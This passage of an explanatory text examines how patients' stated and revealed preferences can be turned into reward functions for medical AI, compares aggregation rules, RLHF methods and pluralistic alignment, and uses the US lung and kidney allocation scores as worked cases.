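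The main difficulty is that real choices contain more noise, because so much outside the survey affects them. A joint model can allow for this by using the same weights for both kinds of data but letting their consistency differ. If *V* is the utility of taking a drug compared with not taking it, the chances of accepting it are:

$$P_{\text{survey}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-V}}, \qquad P_{\text{real}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\lambda V + c)}}$$

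The *scale* λ is below 1 if real choices are less consistent than survey answers. The constant *c* captures anything outside the survey that makes people more or less likely to accept.

Suppose the survey gives weights of 0.10 per month of life and −0.05 per point of nausea risk, and the records give 0.04 and −0.02. In both, a month offsets two points of nausea risk, so multiplying the survey weights by a λ of 0.4 gives the weights from the records. If the records gave 0.04 and −0.005 instead, a month would offset eight points in practice, and no single λ would work because months would need 0.4 and nausea 0.1. An analyst who still fitted one model to both sources would get compromise weights that matched neither the survey answers nor the actual choices.

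The constant, *c*, is a harder problem. With a λ of 0.4 and no constant, the model predicts that 51% of patients will take the drug that has a utility of 0.10. If only 30% do, *c* must be about −0.89. Dividing by λ converts this to −2.2 on the survey's scale, which is as bad as losing 22 months of life. If a developer includes that penalty in the reward function, the system will advise almost everyone against the drug, but without it the system will recommend a drug that most patients did not take.

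Including the penalty *c* in the objective makes sense if it reflects something patients mind, such as weekly clinic trips that the survey omitted, but not if it arises because doctors never told patients about the drug. Zhang and colleagues recommend joint models because they can give more robust estimates. But the fitted model shows only the size of *c*, not its cause, so someone still has to decide whether to include it.

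### Should the objective follow the statement or the act?

Researchers in this field usually judge stated preferences by how well they match behaviour. *Saying yes, doing no?* (Huls, 2022) reports that validity generally means how well a survey reflects patients' true preferences, but that the test of validity outside the survey uses revealed preferences as the "gold standard". This test fits the definition only if people do what they truly prefer.

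Behaviour is the right standard for judging a forecast. A clinic ordering flu vaccine needs to know how many people will turn up, whatever they intended. An AI system that gives advice has a different purpose, and correctly predicting that a patient will stop taking her tablets is no reason for it to advise her to stop.

The case for basing the system's objective on what people do runs as follows:

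1. People facing real consequences have a reason to weigh them carefully, while a survey answer costs nothing.
2. They also know things the survey left out, such as how a drug makes them feel.
3. So when the act and the statement differ, the act reflects more of what matters to the person.
4. The objective should reflect what matters to the person, so it should follow the act.

The case for basing it on what people say starts from the other influences on behaviour:

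1. What people do depends on their values, but also on cravings, prices, habits and other people.
2. Many of these are influences that people would rather be free of, or that have nothing to do with how good a treatment is.
3. A careful survey can set them aside, by describing the options fully and giving people time to think.
4. The objective should reflect people's values and not these influences, so it should follow the statement.

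The smoker who wants to quit is a problem for the third premise of the argument for acts. An analyst who looked only at her purchases would conclude that she values the relief of smoking more than easier breathing, when she values it less than a third as much. A system trained on that conclusion would have no basis for offering her help with quitting. A defender of acts could reply that she has as much right to decide when she buys cigarettes today as she had when she filled in a questionnaire ten weeks ago. That reply is weaker if she has also bought nicotine patches, joined a support group and asked her husband to hide her cigarettes. These are also acts that take money or effort, and they support what she said in the questionnaire.

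But a different smoker, who has never tried to stop and doesn't regret smoking, might tell his doctor he wants to quit simply to give the expected answer. His statement would be misleading for the same reason that the organ survey may have overstated what people would pay to save lives. So the third premise of the argument for statements can fail too, because an interview adds some pressures while removing others.

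The second case is a man who is supposed to take a tablet every day to prevent a stroke. The drug costs him $80 a month, and he fills the prescription every other month so that he can pay his rent. His choice is careful and has real consequences, as the argument for acts requires. He does prefer paying the rent to buying the drug at that price, but it would be a mistake to infer that he cares little about having a stroke. A system that made that inference from his pharmacy records would give the drug a low value even if it later became free.

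Patients' choices can reflect what they can afford as well as what they value. Suppose two people are equally afraid of a stroke, but one can afford $200 a month to prevent it and the other only $50. If developers measure the benefit by what each person pays, the system will give four times as much weight to preventing a stroke in the richer patient. Relying only on stated preferences would avoid this, but if the survey never mentioned cost, the system would keep recommending a tablet that the poorer patient can't afford to take every day.

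When a patient says he wants to avoid a stroke but skips tablets because of their price, his statement is better evidence of how much he wants to avoid one, though his behaviour is a better guide to what he can afford. A sensible objective would use both, so that the system recommends a cheaper drug if one works nearly as well. Price still matters to his values, because money he spends on tablets can't go towards rent, but the developer should record it separately instead of inferring that he values his health less.

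A third position is that an objective should follow what the person would want after *informed reflection*, with the relevant facts, time to think and no pressure. Both answers and actions can rest on false beliefs or haste, so each is only evidence of that considered judgement. The smoker would need to know how hard withdrawal is and how much her health would improve. The man with the prescription would need to consider what he would choose if the drug were free, and what he would give up to pay $80 for it.

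This position handles both cases well but has difficulties. Nobody can observe what a person would want under ideal conditions, so developers could substitute their own view of what is good for patients. People may also construct their preferences as they reflect, in which case a different conversation could lead to a different answer. And Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't establish which acts are mistakes. The best safeguard against developers substituting their own views is to let actual patients make the final decision. If the smoker considers all the facts and says she would rather go on smoking, the objective should accept that, even if her doctor is disappointed.

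The most useful response to a mismatch may be to ask the patient why, as the Dutch flu researchers did. If a patient says that preventing a stroke is her priority but her pharmacy records show missed refills, the reason determines what the system should change. If she forgot, she needs a reminder, and her weights don't need to change. If the tablets make her dizzy, the survey left out a side effect that matters to her, and the reward function should include it. If she no longer wants the treatment, her earlier answers are out of date.

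## Combining the preferences of many patients

If two patients disagree about which of two drugs is better, each can take the one they prefer. A hospital that writes one sedation protocol for its intensive care unit, or a developer who trains one reward model for a chatbot, can't satisfy everyone this way. *Aggregation* means combining the preferences of many people into one ranking or reward function. Several rules for aggregation exist, and they can give opposite answers for the same group of patients.

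### What each rule needs to know

Suppose a health service can offer only one of two treatments. Of every 100 patients, 60 slightly prefer treatment A, with a utility gap of 0.2, and 40 strongly prefer treatment B, with a gap of 3.

The *average utility* rule chooses the option with the highest mean utility. Offering A instead of B raises the total utility of the first 60 patients by 12 units and lowers that of the other 40 by 120, so this rule chooses B. A *majority vote* counts only which option each patient prefers, so A wins by 60 to 40. The *Borda count* scores each option by the average share of head-to-head comparisons it wins against the others. With two options and no mistakes in the comparisons, it chooses the same option as a majority vote, but with three or more it may not. The *max-min* rule chooses the option under which the worst-off group does best.

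| Rule | What it needs from each patient | What must be comparable between patients | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | The size of the gap between options | Gaps in utility | B |
| Majority vote | The preferred option | Nothing | A |
| Borda count | A ranking of all the options | Nothing | A |
| Max-min | How well off each option would leave them | Levels of utility | Depends on where each patient's scale starts |

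Averaging utilities makes sense only if a difference of 3 for one patient matters 15 times as much as a difference of 0.2 for another. No survey measures this directly, so researchers adopt a common scale by convention. The standard gamble and the time trade-off score full health as 1 and death as 0 for everyone, which assumes that the difference between the two is worth the same to each person. Another convention is to make each person's weights add up to 1. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) did this in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* before averaging the weights of 26 people.

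The convention can determine the result. If a researcher rescaled the example so that each patient's worse treatment scored 0 and their better one scored 1, every gap would be 1, and the average utility rule would choose A, as a majority vote does.

The max-min rule is even more sensitive. Suppose the service could allocate treatments by lottery. If each patient's worse treatment scores 0 and the gaps stay as they were, the patients who prefer A can never score above 0.2, so max-min treats them as the badly off group and gives A 94% of the time. If each patient's *better* treatment scores 0 instead, the patients who prefer B could fall to −3 and the others only to −0.2, so max-min gives B 94% of the time. The gaps are identical in both cases, so no number of comparisons between A and B could show which scoring is right.

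It is also unclear how much priority the public wants to give the worst off. In ISPOR's *Is There a General Preference for the Worse Off*, 606 people interviewed in Norway first valued health states in a time trade-off, then chose between treating a group in worse health that would gain less and a group in better health that would gain more. When the researchers measured the gains by each person's own valuations, the preference for helping the worse off was weaker than earlier work had suggested.

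### Pooled comparisons as a vote

A developer who trains one reward model on everyone's comparisons has chosen an aggregation rule, perhaps without realising it. Suppose the 100 patients answer according to the logit choice model. Those with a gap of 0.2 in favour of A choose it 55% of the time, and those with a gap of 3 in favour of B choose A 4.7% of the time. The overall share of answers in favour of A is:

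$$0.6 \times 0.550 + 0.4 \times 0.047 \approx 0.35$$

The reward model that best fits these answers scores B higher than A by ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62. If everyone had answered without error, A would have won 60% of the comparisons and the reward model would have ranked A higher. The mistakes change the result because their frequency depends on strength of preference. People who are nearly indifferent often choose the option they like less, and people with strong preferences rarely do.

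Comparisons carry only some information about how strongly patients prefer an option, because the chance of choosing it levels off near 100% as the preference gets stronger. Suppose 80% of patients prefer A by 1 unit of utility and 20% prefer B by 6. Average utility favours B, by 1.2 to 0.8, but patients choose A in about 59% of comparisons. Doubling a patient's preference for B from 3 to 6 raises the chance of choosing B only from 95.3% to 99.8%, so it barely changes the data used to train the reward model.

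*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a reward model trained on pooled data with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks options by their Borda counts if every pair of options is equally likely to come up.

Ranking by Borda count can produce surprising results when there are more than two options. Suppose 60 patients rank three treatments A, B, C and the other 40 rank them B, C, A, and that nobody makes mistakes. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so its Borda count is 60%. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, so its Borda count is 70%. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although a majority prefers A to either alternative. Leaving out C, which no patient ranks first, would change the system's recommendation from B to A.

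The Borda count also rewards tactical answers, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the 60 patients who prefer A pretended to like B least, B's count would fall to 40% and A would win. People with a stake in the result may be tempted to do this. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) gives the example of transplant centres. Small rural centres gain when organs travel further, while urban centres lose, so staff at either may misstate their preferences.

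Pooling preferences can hurt a minority even when everyone reports their preferences honestly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The reward model therefore gives that information a low score, although it matters a great deal to the students who need it. A chatbot for patients could stop mentioning help with drug costs for the same reason.

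Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking of answers by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They propose giving each answer a range of scores instead of a single number. Developers can then detect disagreement from a wide range, but they still have to decide how to resolve it.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average utility pooling can lose. They describe the single reward model as the utility function of a "mythical" user whom nobody has met. Their measure, *distortion*, is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the trained policy delivers, in the worst case. They put every person's utilities between 0 and 1 and assume logit choices, with a parameter β for how closely choices follow utility. If each person makes only one comparison,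 no method can guarantee a distortion below:

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \times \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

At a β of 5, people choose the best possible option over the worst possible one 99.3% of the time, and the formula gives about 2.5. In the worst case, patients therefore get about 39% of the average utility they could have had. Standard reward-model training can do much worse, especially because developers usually keep the trained model close to its starting point. An alternative, *Nash learning from human feedback*, matches the limit. It looks for a policy that no other policy would beat in a head-to-head vote, so it would choose A in the three-treatment example. These figures describe the worst possible populations, and a real group of patients could lose far less.

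### Consistency mistaken for strength

The pooled example assumed that all 100 patients answered with the same care. If they didn't, ranking B first may be a mistake. *Experimental measurement of preferences in health care using best-worst scaling (BWS)* gives each person a scale, σ, which multiplies their utilities and is larger if they answer more consistently, like the λ in a joint model of survey answers and real choices. An analyst can estimate only the product of σ and the utility gap. The 60 patients who chose A 55% of the time may have been nearly indifferent, with a gap of 0.2 and a σ of 1. But they may have cared just as much as the others, with a gap of 3 and a σ of about 0.07, because they were exhausted or found the questions confusing. In that case, A has the higher average utility (the totals across the 100 patients are 180 units for A and 120 for B), but the reward model still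 ranks B first because pooling gives less weight to patients who found the survey difficult.

The same problem affects comparisons between groups. If older patients' weights for months of life and nausea risk are both half as large as younger patients', the two groups still trade months against nausea at the same rate. The difference in weights could come entirely from older patients answering less consistently, so it is not enough to conclude that they care half as much about living longer.

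*Taste or Scale?* (2026), published in *Medical Decision Making*, warns that differences in how consistently groups answer can look like differences in their preferences. Some researchers model the two separately. *Preference heterogeneity in health valuation*, an analysis of how people in Peru value health states, sorts respondents into classes with different preferences and, independently, into classes with different levels of consistency. This works because a change in consistency multiplies every weight by the same number, while a change in relative preferences alters the ratios between weights. The method can't distinguish a group that feels more strongly about everything from one that answers more carefully.

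*MixDPO* (2026) notes that methods for training language models on diverse preferences generally assume everyone expresses preferences with the same strength or reliability.

### Separate models for separate groups

One remedy is to train a reward model for each group instead of averaging across groups. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) first measured the harm a single reward model can do. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different tastes. A single reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70% accuracy when the groups were equal in size, but with 42% accuracy, worse than chance, when the first group was ten times as large.

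The method starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices. It retrains each model on its own raters, reassigns everyone, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It then trains the policy with the max-min rule, finding the group with the lowest expected reward at each step and adjusting the policy in that group's favour. One test again used GPT-4 as the judge instead of people. By the minority's standards, GPT-4 preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 60% of the time, compared with 45% for a single reward model trained on the ten-to-one data. By the majority's standards, the figures were 57.5% and 55.1%.

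This approach has several costs:

- **It assumes comparable levels.** Bradley-Terry training leaves each group's starting point arbitrary, so the group with the "lowest reward" may only have a scale that starts lower.
- **It needs enough data from the minority.** Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated one of the experiments with smaller minorities and found that the method needed a share of about 20% to bring them close to parity.
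- **It is expensive.** *MPO* (2025) cites unstable training and the computing cost of several reward models.

Mukherjee and colleagues reduce the data problem by using everyone's comparisons to learn a shared set of features, and each group's comparisons only to learn how that group weights them. This improved win rates by up to 20%. The method should help when a minority values the same things as other groups but weights them differently, but it can't capture a concern that hardly anyone in the data expressed.

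Health economists use a similar method called *latent class analysis*. The analyst assumes that the population contains a few hidden groups, estimates a set of weights for each, and calculates the chance that each respondent belongs to each group. The analyst still has to choose the number of groups, and a new patient must answer some questions before a system can place her in one. *Latent Preference Bandits* (2025) defines the groups by how their members rank treatments, so two patients who agree on the order can share a group even if one gives much higher scores.

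Developers may already know which groups matter, such as people over 70 or people with diabetes, but many patients belong to more than one. Ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 combinations, and most would contain too few people to train a model. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a way to train one policy that adapts to a person's groups and limits distortion in all of them. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, average distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning on the pooled data.

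The advantage comes partly from not having to give everyone the same thing. If the health service in the first example could offer both treatments and tell the patients apart, it would give A to 60 and B to 40, and would not need to aggregate their preferences. The extreme version of this approach is a separate reward model for each patient. Blair, Larson and Law (2025) note in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* that developers can still combine such models afterwards, under a rule they have chosen openly, but that each model is based on less data.

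Coffee ratings and simulated raters are weak evidence about patients, and recent work on health data has mostly tried other approaches. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a majority vote. Three physicians chose the better of two answers to each of 7,034 medical questions. They were unanimous on 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the remaining 3,150 or so, but the vote recorded both kinds of pair in the same way. Training on all three labels would have preserved the disagreement without requiring any more labels.

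Other researchers want chatbots to represent a range of views instead of combining them. A chatbot could set out all the reasonable answers, adopt a particular outlook on request, or give each answer as often as people in a population would. *VITAL* (2025) introduced a dataset for testing these abilities on health questions and found no earlier one devoted to health. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) reports that simulating diverse perspectives improved all three abilities in seven language models. However, the value of a simulated perspective depends on how closely it matches what real patients think. Representing a range of views also doesn't help a hospital that needs a single protocol.

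### Whose preferences count

Every rule so far assumes that we already know whose preferences to combine. In health, there is a long-running dispute about whose to include. People who live with a condition often rate it higher than members of the public who imagine having it. Suppose patients give life with a spinal injury a utility of 0.8 and the public gives it 0.6. Health economists multiply utility by years of life to get *quality-adjusted life years* (QALYs). Curing the injury for someone with ten years to live gains 2 QALYs on the patients' values and 4 on the public's. But a heart operation that gives someone with the injury ten more years of life gains 8 QALYs on the patients' values and 6 on the public's. Compared with a system that used the public's values, one that used patients' values would give lower priority to curing the injury and higher priority to saving the lives of people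 who have it, so neither choice consistently favours people with the condition.

Rogowski and John (2024), in *Preferences as fairness judgments*, review an argument for using the public's preferences, which is that public insurers should follow the preferences of everyone they cover because they spend money collected through taxes or compulsory contributions. Members of the public also have less reason than patients to favour a particular disease. However, they may not know enough about the conditions they are judging. Rogowski and John note that people who imagine a disability can misjudge how well they would adapt to it.

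Patients know what living with their condition is like, but adaptation complicates their answers. A woman who has learned new skills and found new interests since her injury has good grounds for rating her life highly. Someone who has stopped expecting relief from pain may also give a high rating. Rogowski and John give the example of deprived groups who have grown used to untreated neck or tooth pain. It would be perverse for a system to give their treatment low priority because they had stopped complaining. Researchers can't tell from the rating alone which kind of adaptation produced it, so they need to ask patients what changed.

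Clinicians have seen many patients with a condition and know more about the likely outcomes. Lyu and colleagues replaced the original users' choices with physicians' to get judgements with a clinical basis. Each physician agreed with the users on 60% to 64% of the pairs. Judging from their votes, any two physicians agreed on about 70%, so physicians did not disagree with users much more often than with each other. Physicians are the right judges of whether a dose is safe, but the case for following their taste on how blunt or long an answer should be seems weaker.

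Clinicians' choices may not track safety closely. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) analysed 5,146 clinical comparisons and attributed 48.3% of the explained variation in clinicians' preferences to accuracy and harmlessness, and 51.7% to length, clarity and completeness. In urology, length, clarity and completeness accounted for 66.4%. These figures are weaker evidence of a problem than they seem, because an incomplete answer that omits a warning can also be unsafe.

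Much of the dispute eases if each group answers the questions it is best placed to answer. Clinicians can estimate what a treatment will do, patients can say what living with the result is like, and the public has the strongest claim to decide how to divide a fixed budget. The budget decision is still hard to settle because people's preferences conflict and some may be unfair; for example, a majority might be content to put disabled people last.

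For that reason, Rogowski and John reject the idea that a public insurer should simply maximise the satisfaction of preferences. They propose instead that representatives of the people affected negotiate the criteria and weights, with surveys used to check the result. Keswani and colleagues similarly suggest combining in-depth interviews with citizens' assemblies for kidney allocation. A developer could still turn the negotiated weights into a reward function, but would have to return to the representatives whenever the system met a trade-off they had not discussed.

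## Organ allocation: elicited weights in a working algorithm

Since March 2023, a computer in the United States has ranked people waiting for a lung transplant by a weighted sum of features such as how urgently they need one and how far they are from the donor. The ranking determines who is offered a donated lung first. The formula involves no machine learning, but it has the same form as a reward function built from survey weights. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the national rules for allocating donated organs, asked patients and professionals to weigh these features against one another before it chose the weights.

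### The weights implied by the old rules

Under the previous rules, the computer sorted candidates for an adult donor's lungs into 36 classes by distance, age and blood type. The nearest zone extended 250 nautical miles from the donor's hospital. Within each class, the computer ranked candidates aged 12 or over by a medical score from 0 to 100. This score combined expected survival over the next year with and without a transplant, giving survival without a transplant twice as much weight. The score could not move a candidate into a higher class, so a very ill patient 251 nautical miles away with a score of 90 came after a patient 249 nautical miles away with a score of 30.

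Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, estimated the weights implicit in these rules. They took 6,466 rankings from 2018, with an average of 402 candidates each, and fitted a version of the logit choice model. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the first candidate out of everyone, the second out of everyone left, and so on. The fitted priority of a candidate for an adult donor's lungs is:

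$$V = 0.040 \times \text{medical score} - 0.007 \times \text{distance} - 1.601 \times \text{child} + 1.008 \times \text{blood}$$

Distance is in nautical miles. *Child* is 1 for candidates under 12 and 0 for everyone else, and *blood* is 1 if the candidate has the donor's blood type and −1 if the types differ but are compatible. With these weights, 25 points of medical score offset 143 nautical miles, and having the donor's blood type offsets 288.

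Suppose patient A is 200 miles away with a medical score of 50, patient B is 251 miles away with a score of 90, and both have the donor's blood type. A's priority is 2.000 − 1.400 + 1.008 = 1.608, and B's is 3.600 − 1.757 + 1.008 = 2.851. The formula puts B first, but the old rules put A first. Overall, the formula's rankings were still close to the real ones, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 (1 means an identical order).

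Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*, reports that distance had 81% of the total weight under the old rules. Like other measures of relative importance, this percentage depends on the range of values compared. The 81% comes from comparing a candidate at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, which Alcorn notes may be too far to transport a lung. If the range stops at 1,000 miles, the same formula gives distance 48%, and at 500 miles it gives 32%, slightly less than the medical score's 35%.

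### Preferences, or the effects of a rule

Stewart and colleagues call their work a revealed preference analysis, although a fixed rule, rather than people, produced the rankings they analysed. The same inputs would always produce the same ranking, so the random element in their logit model represents only how badly a weighted sum describes the rule. In a logit model of people's choices, it can represent inconsistency.

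The fit is worst for distance, which was decisive between zones but irrelevant within them, so the figure of −0.007 per mile blends two extremes. The weights make 25 points of medical score worth 143 miles, but committee members may never have believed this, and Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that their weights may not reflect what policymakers intended. Hüyük and colleagues also recovered a rule-maker's priorities, using liver records, but their model, unlike this one, could represent a strict order.

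Even if policymakers had chosen −0.007 deliberately, it would not show how much they cared about distance for its own sake. Lungs deteriorate outside the body, and long flights are expensive and take up surgeons' time. A better way of preserving lungs would justify a smaller weight on distance without any change in values. The fitted weights were still useful as a baseline, because they let OPTN ask people whether they wanted the trade-offs built into its rules.

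### From paired judgements to weights

To find out, OPTN used the *analytic hierarchy process*. A participant compares two attributes at a time and judges how many times as important one is as the other, from 1 (equal) to 9 (extremely more important). Suppose she says that urgency counts twice as much as survival after the transplant and four times as much as distance, and that survival counts twice as much as distance. Her answers fill a table in which each number compares the row with the column:

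| | Urgency | Survival | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Urgency** | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| **Survival** | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| **Distance** | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

If distance counts as 1, survival counts as 2 and urgency as 4. Dividing by their sum gives weights of 4/7 (57%) for urgency, 2/7 (29%) for survival and 1/7 (14%) for distance.

These answers are consistent, because two times two is four. If she had said that urgency counts nine times as much as distance, they would conflict, and the method would produce compromise weights of 65% for urgency, 25% for survival and 10% for distance. The scale can also force a conflict. Someone who thinks urgency counts five times as much as survival, and survival five times as much as distance, would need to answer 25 when comparing urgency with distance, but the scale stops at 9.

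A more basic objection is that people may not think in ratios. The lung exercise labelled a ratio of 3 as a "moderate" preference and 5 as a "strong" one. With only two attributes, a moderate preference produces weights of 75% and 25%. If the designers had labelled 2 as "moderate" instead, the same opinion would have produced weights of 67% and 33%.

The question also leaves amounts unspecified, as the simplest form of best-worst scaling does. Two participants could agree about every actual pair of patients but answer differently because one pictures a two-hour drive and the other pictures a flight across the country.

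Critics also point to *rank reversal*. In the full version of the method, people compare both attributes and options in pairs, and adding a new option can reverse the order of two existing ones. The lung score avoids this problem, which would be alarming in a waiting list, because OPTN used the method only to set the weights. Each candidate earns between 0 and 1 for each attribute on a fixed scale, regardless of who else is waiting.

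### What the transplant community wanted

The lung exercise ran from August to early October 2020 and had 196 participants, who took eight minutes on average. Of these, 44% were transplant hospital professionals and 31% were patients or recipients' relatives. The table compares the old rules with the preferences of OPTN's lung committee and the wider community, and with the weights in use since. The community figures give six participant groups equal influence, regardless of size.

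| Attribute | Old rules | Committee | Community | Adopted in 2023 | From May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7% | 27% | 18% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Survival after transplant | 3% | 10% | 19% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Age (priority for under-18s) | 4% | 26% | 22% | 20% | 18.9% |
| Being biologically hard to match | 5% | 19% | 18% | 15% | 14.2% |
| Having donated an organ | – | 9% | 11% | 5% | 4.7% |
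| Distance and ease of placement | 81% | 9% | 10% | 10% | 15% |

Alcorn's table gives the committee's weight on biology as 10%, but that column adds up to only 91%. The 54% he reports for the committee's total weight on equity implies that the biology weight should be 19%. The old 4% weight on age worked against children when the donor was an adult.

The community gave distance far less weight than the old rules had. The fall from 81% to 10% exaggerates the change, because the first figure depends on that 4,415-mile range and the second on whatever distances participants had in mind. But distance also came last when Alcorn ranked the attributes by their average position across the six groups, and that ranking doesn't require comparing the two percentages.

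Alcorn's report classes priority for children, hard-to-match patients and past donors as equity, and the rest as utility. The old rules gave equity 9% of the weight, while the community gave it about half. All six groups also wanted survival after the transplant to make up more than a third of the medical score. The general public almost reversed the old balance, giving 64% to survival after the transplant and 36% to urgency.

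These averages leaned only moderately either way because patients and hospital professionals gave some extreme answers in both directions when they compared urgency with survival. One participant rejected the choice altogether because they thought what mattered was how much longer someone would live with a transplant than without one.

### The score in use

In setting the final weights, the committee had to consider federal law, its own priorities and computer simulations as well as the results of the exercise. The adopted score gives equity a weight of 40%, less than either the committee or the community gave it in 2020.

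OPTN (2024) found that the transplant rate rose 16% between the year before the policy and its first year, from 281 to 327 per 100 patient-years. The rate at which people died waiting or became too ill for a transplant fell 29%, from 24 to 17 per 100 patient-years. OPTN's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy* adds that survival six months after a transplant had not changed, so the extra transplants do not seem to have worsened short-term outcomes.

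A comparison of two years can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the supply of donors. Fewer deaths also don't show that the weights match people's values, because almost everyone wants fewer deaths, and many other sets of weights that relaxed the old boundaries might have achieved the same reduction. The results are better evidence that the old zones did harm than that being a past donor should carry 5% of the weight and being a child 20%.

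The designers had also relied on faulty simulations of the policy, which did not screen out incompatible blood types, according to OPTN's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants*. OPTN discovered this in July 2023, four months after the launch, and changed the policy in September to improve access for patients with type O blood. Nobody's values had changed, but the points had not had the effect their designers expected.

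Other problems took longer to appear. When the lung committee reviewed two years of data, the meeting summary (OPTN, 2025) recorded a concern that patients in one diagnostic group were more likely to die or become too ill for a transplant while waiting, even after a review board had granted them an exception. The score may therefore underestimate the urgency of their cases, and raising the weight on urgency for everyone would not correct that. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* reports better access for women and short patients, but continuing disadvantages for patients with type O blood and those whose antibodies rule out most donors.

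### More weight for distance

The organisations that recover organs sometimes skip candidates in the ranking to place an organ with a hospital that will take it, a practice called *allocation out of sequence*. In October 2025 the federal agency that oversees OPTN reported that this had become more common for lungs since the new score began. The following month OPTN's board voted to raise the weight on placement from 10% to 15% and to cut the other weights in proportion. In its *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, OPTN says the change is meant to shorten journeys, simplify logistics and improve compliance, but acknowledges that it will not end the practice.

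The weight on distance rose by five percentage points, and its ratio to the weight on urgency rose by 59%, from 10/25 to 15/23.6. OPTN also changed the distance scale, so the effect on a particular patient may be larger or smaller.

The lung committee had voted unanimously against changing the points, as the Lung Transplant Foundation noted in its campaign to reverse the decision. The University of Minnesota's lung transplant programme warned in a public comment that early modelling suggested more deaths among patients who are hard to match. The new weights took effect in May 2026 under an emergency procedure, before the public could comment. When comments closed on 3 July, the board had not yet decided whether to make the new weights permanent.

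There is a reasonable argument for the board's decision. If hospitals and recovery organisations ignore the ranking, patients don't get the priority the consultation gave them, so a score that people follow could serve the community's values better than one they bypass. But that depends on whether the extra weight on distance makes people follow the ranking, and the Minnesota programme complained that the transplant community had not seen enough evidence that it would. The decision also changes what the weight means, because the 10% reflected how much people thought distance should matter, while the extra 5 points are meant to change how organisations behave.

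### Kidneys: asking for outcomes instead of weights

OPTN held a similar exercise for kidneys in early 2022. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports that 431 people took part, and that they ranked medical urgency first and closeness to the donor last. This time participants compared descriptions of patients, such as someone who can no longer have dialysis and "a very nearby candidate". Four days in, OPTN clarified that participants should assume the other patient was a very long flight away, which made the difference in distance less vague.

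Hospital professionals made up 65% of the participants, patients 10% and the general public 1%, so a simple average would mostly reflect the professionals' views. Larkin also presents results that give six groups equal influence, but this creates a different distortion, because about four members of the public then count for as much as some 280 professionals.

Several participants also commented that distance should count for more when a kidney is of poor quality, because it may not survive a long journey or a long search for someone to accept it. Fixed weights can't account for this, but OPTN's design does so with *donor modifiers*, which change the effect of an attribute according to the donor.

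The scale for each attribute matters as much as its weight. *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (Temple, 2025) describes a draft scale on which a candidate 250 nautical miles from the donor gets 85% of the points for distance, one 500 miles away gets 25%, and one 5,181 miles away gets none. If distance were worth 10 points in total, a candidate 500 miles away would get 6 points fewer than one 250 miles away, but would lose only 2.5 more points by being another 4,681 miles away. Participants gave their views on the importance of distance, but not on the shape of this curve.

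After an initial round of simulations, the kidney committee began working with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on a different approach. The committee listed the outcomes it wanted, such as no loss of access for patients with blood types O and B, equal access for patients with different levels of antibodies, and shorter journeys, especially for lower-quality kidneys. MIT's software then searched for weights that balanced these objectives and showed the committee how changing a priority would affect the results. Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues say in *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* (2025) that policymakers' analytical tools had advanced little since computer simulation arrived in 1995.

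This approach has an advantage over ratio judgements, because a committee member may not know whether distance deserves 10% or 15% of the weight but can say which of two sets of results is better. Someone still has to choose when the objectives conflict, and the answer is only as reliable as the simulation. Temple reports that the best of nine candidate models slightly underestimated how many kidneys would go unused, and that none could reliably simulate how long kidneys spend in cold storage.

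The objectives also changed during the work, when OPTN's board told the committee in September 2023 to reduce the number of kidneys that went unused and the number placed out of sequence. *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* (Yu, 2026) reports that 4,595 kidneys bypassed the standard order in 2024, or 22.6% of transplants from deceased donors. Better weights alone would have made little difference for those kidneys. According to OPTN (2025), the new kidney score has been on hold since July 2025, before it was used to allocate any kidneys.

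### Breaking ties in kidney exchange

Some patients have a relative or friend who is willing to give them a kidney but medically incompatible. In a *kidney exchange*, such pairs swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and often finds several equally large sets. Suppose one patient has type A blood and a type B donor, and two other patients have type B blood and type A donors. The first pair can swap with either of the others, but not both. The standard algorithm's choice between those two pairs depends on details of the software.

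Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used people's moral judgements to make that choice. They first asked 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to name four attributes that a kidney policy should consider and four that it should not. Age was a popular answer (80 for and 10 against), though the instructions had mentioned it as an example. Health behaviours such as diet and drug use came next (53 for and 5 against), followed by general health (44 for and 9 against).

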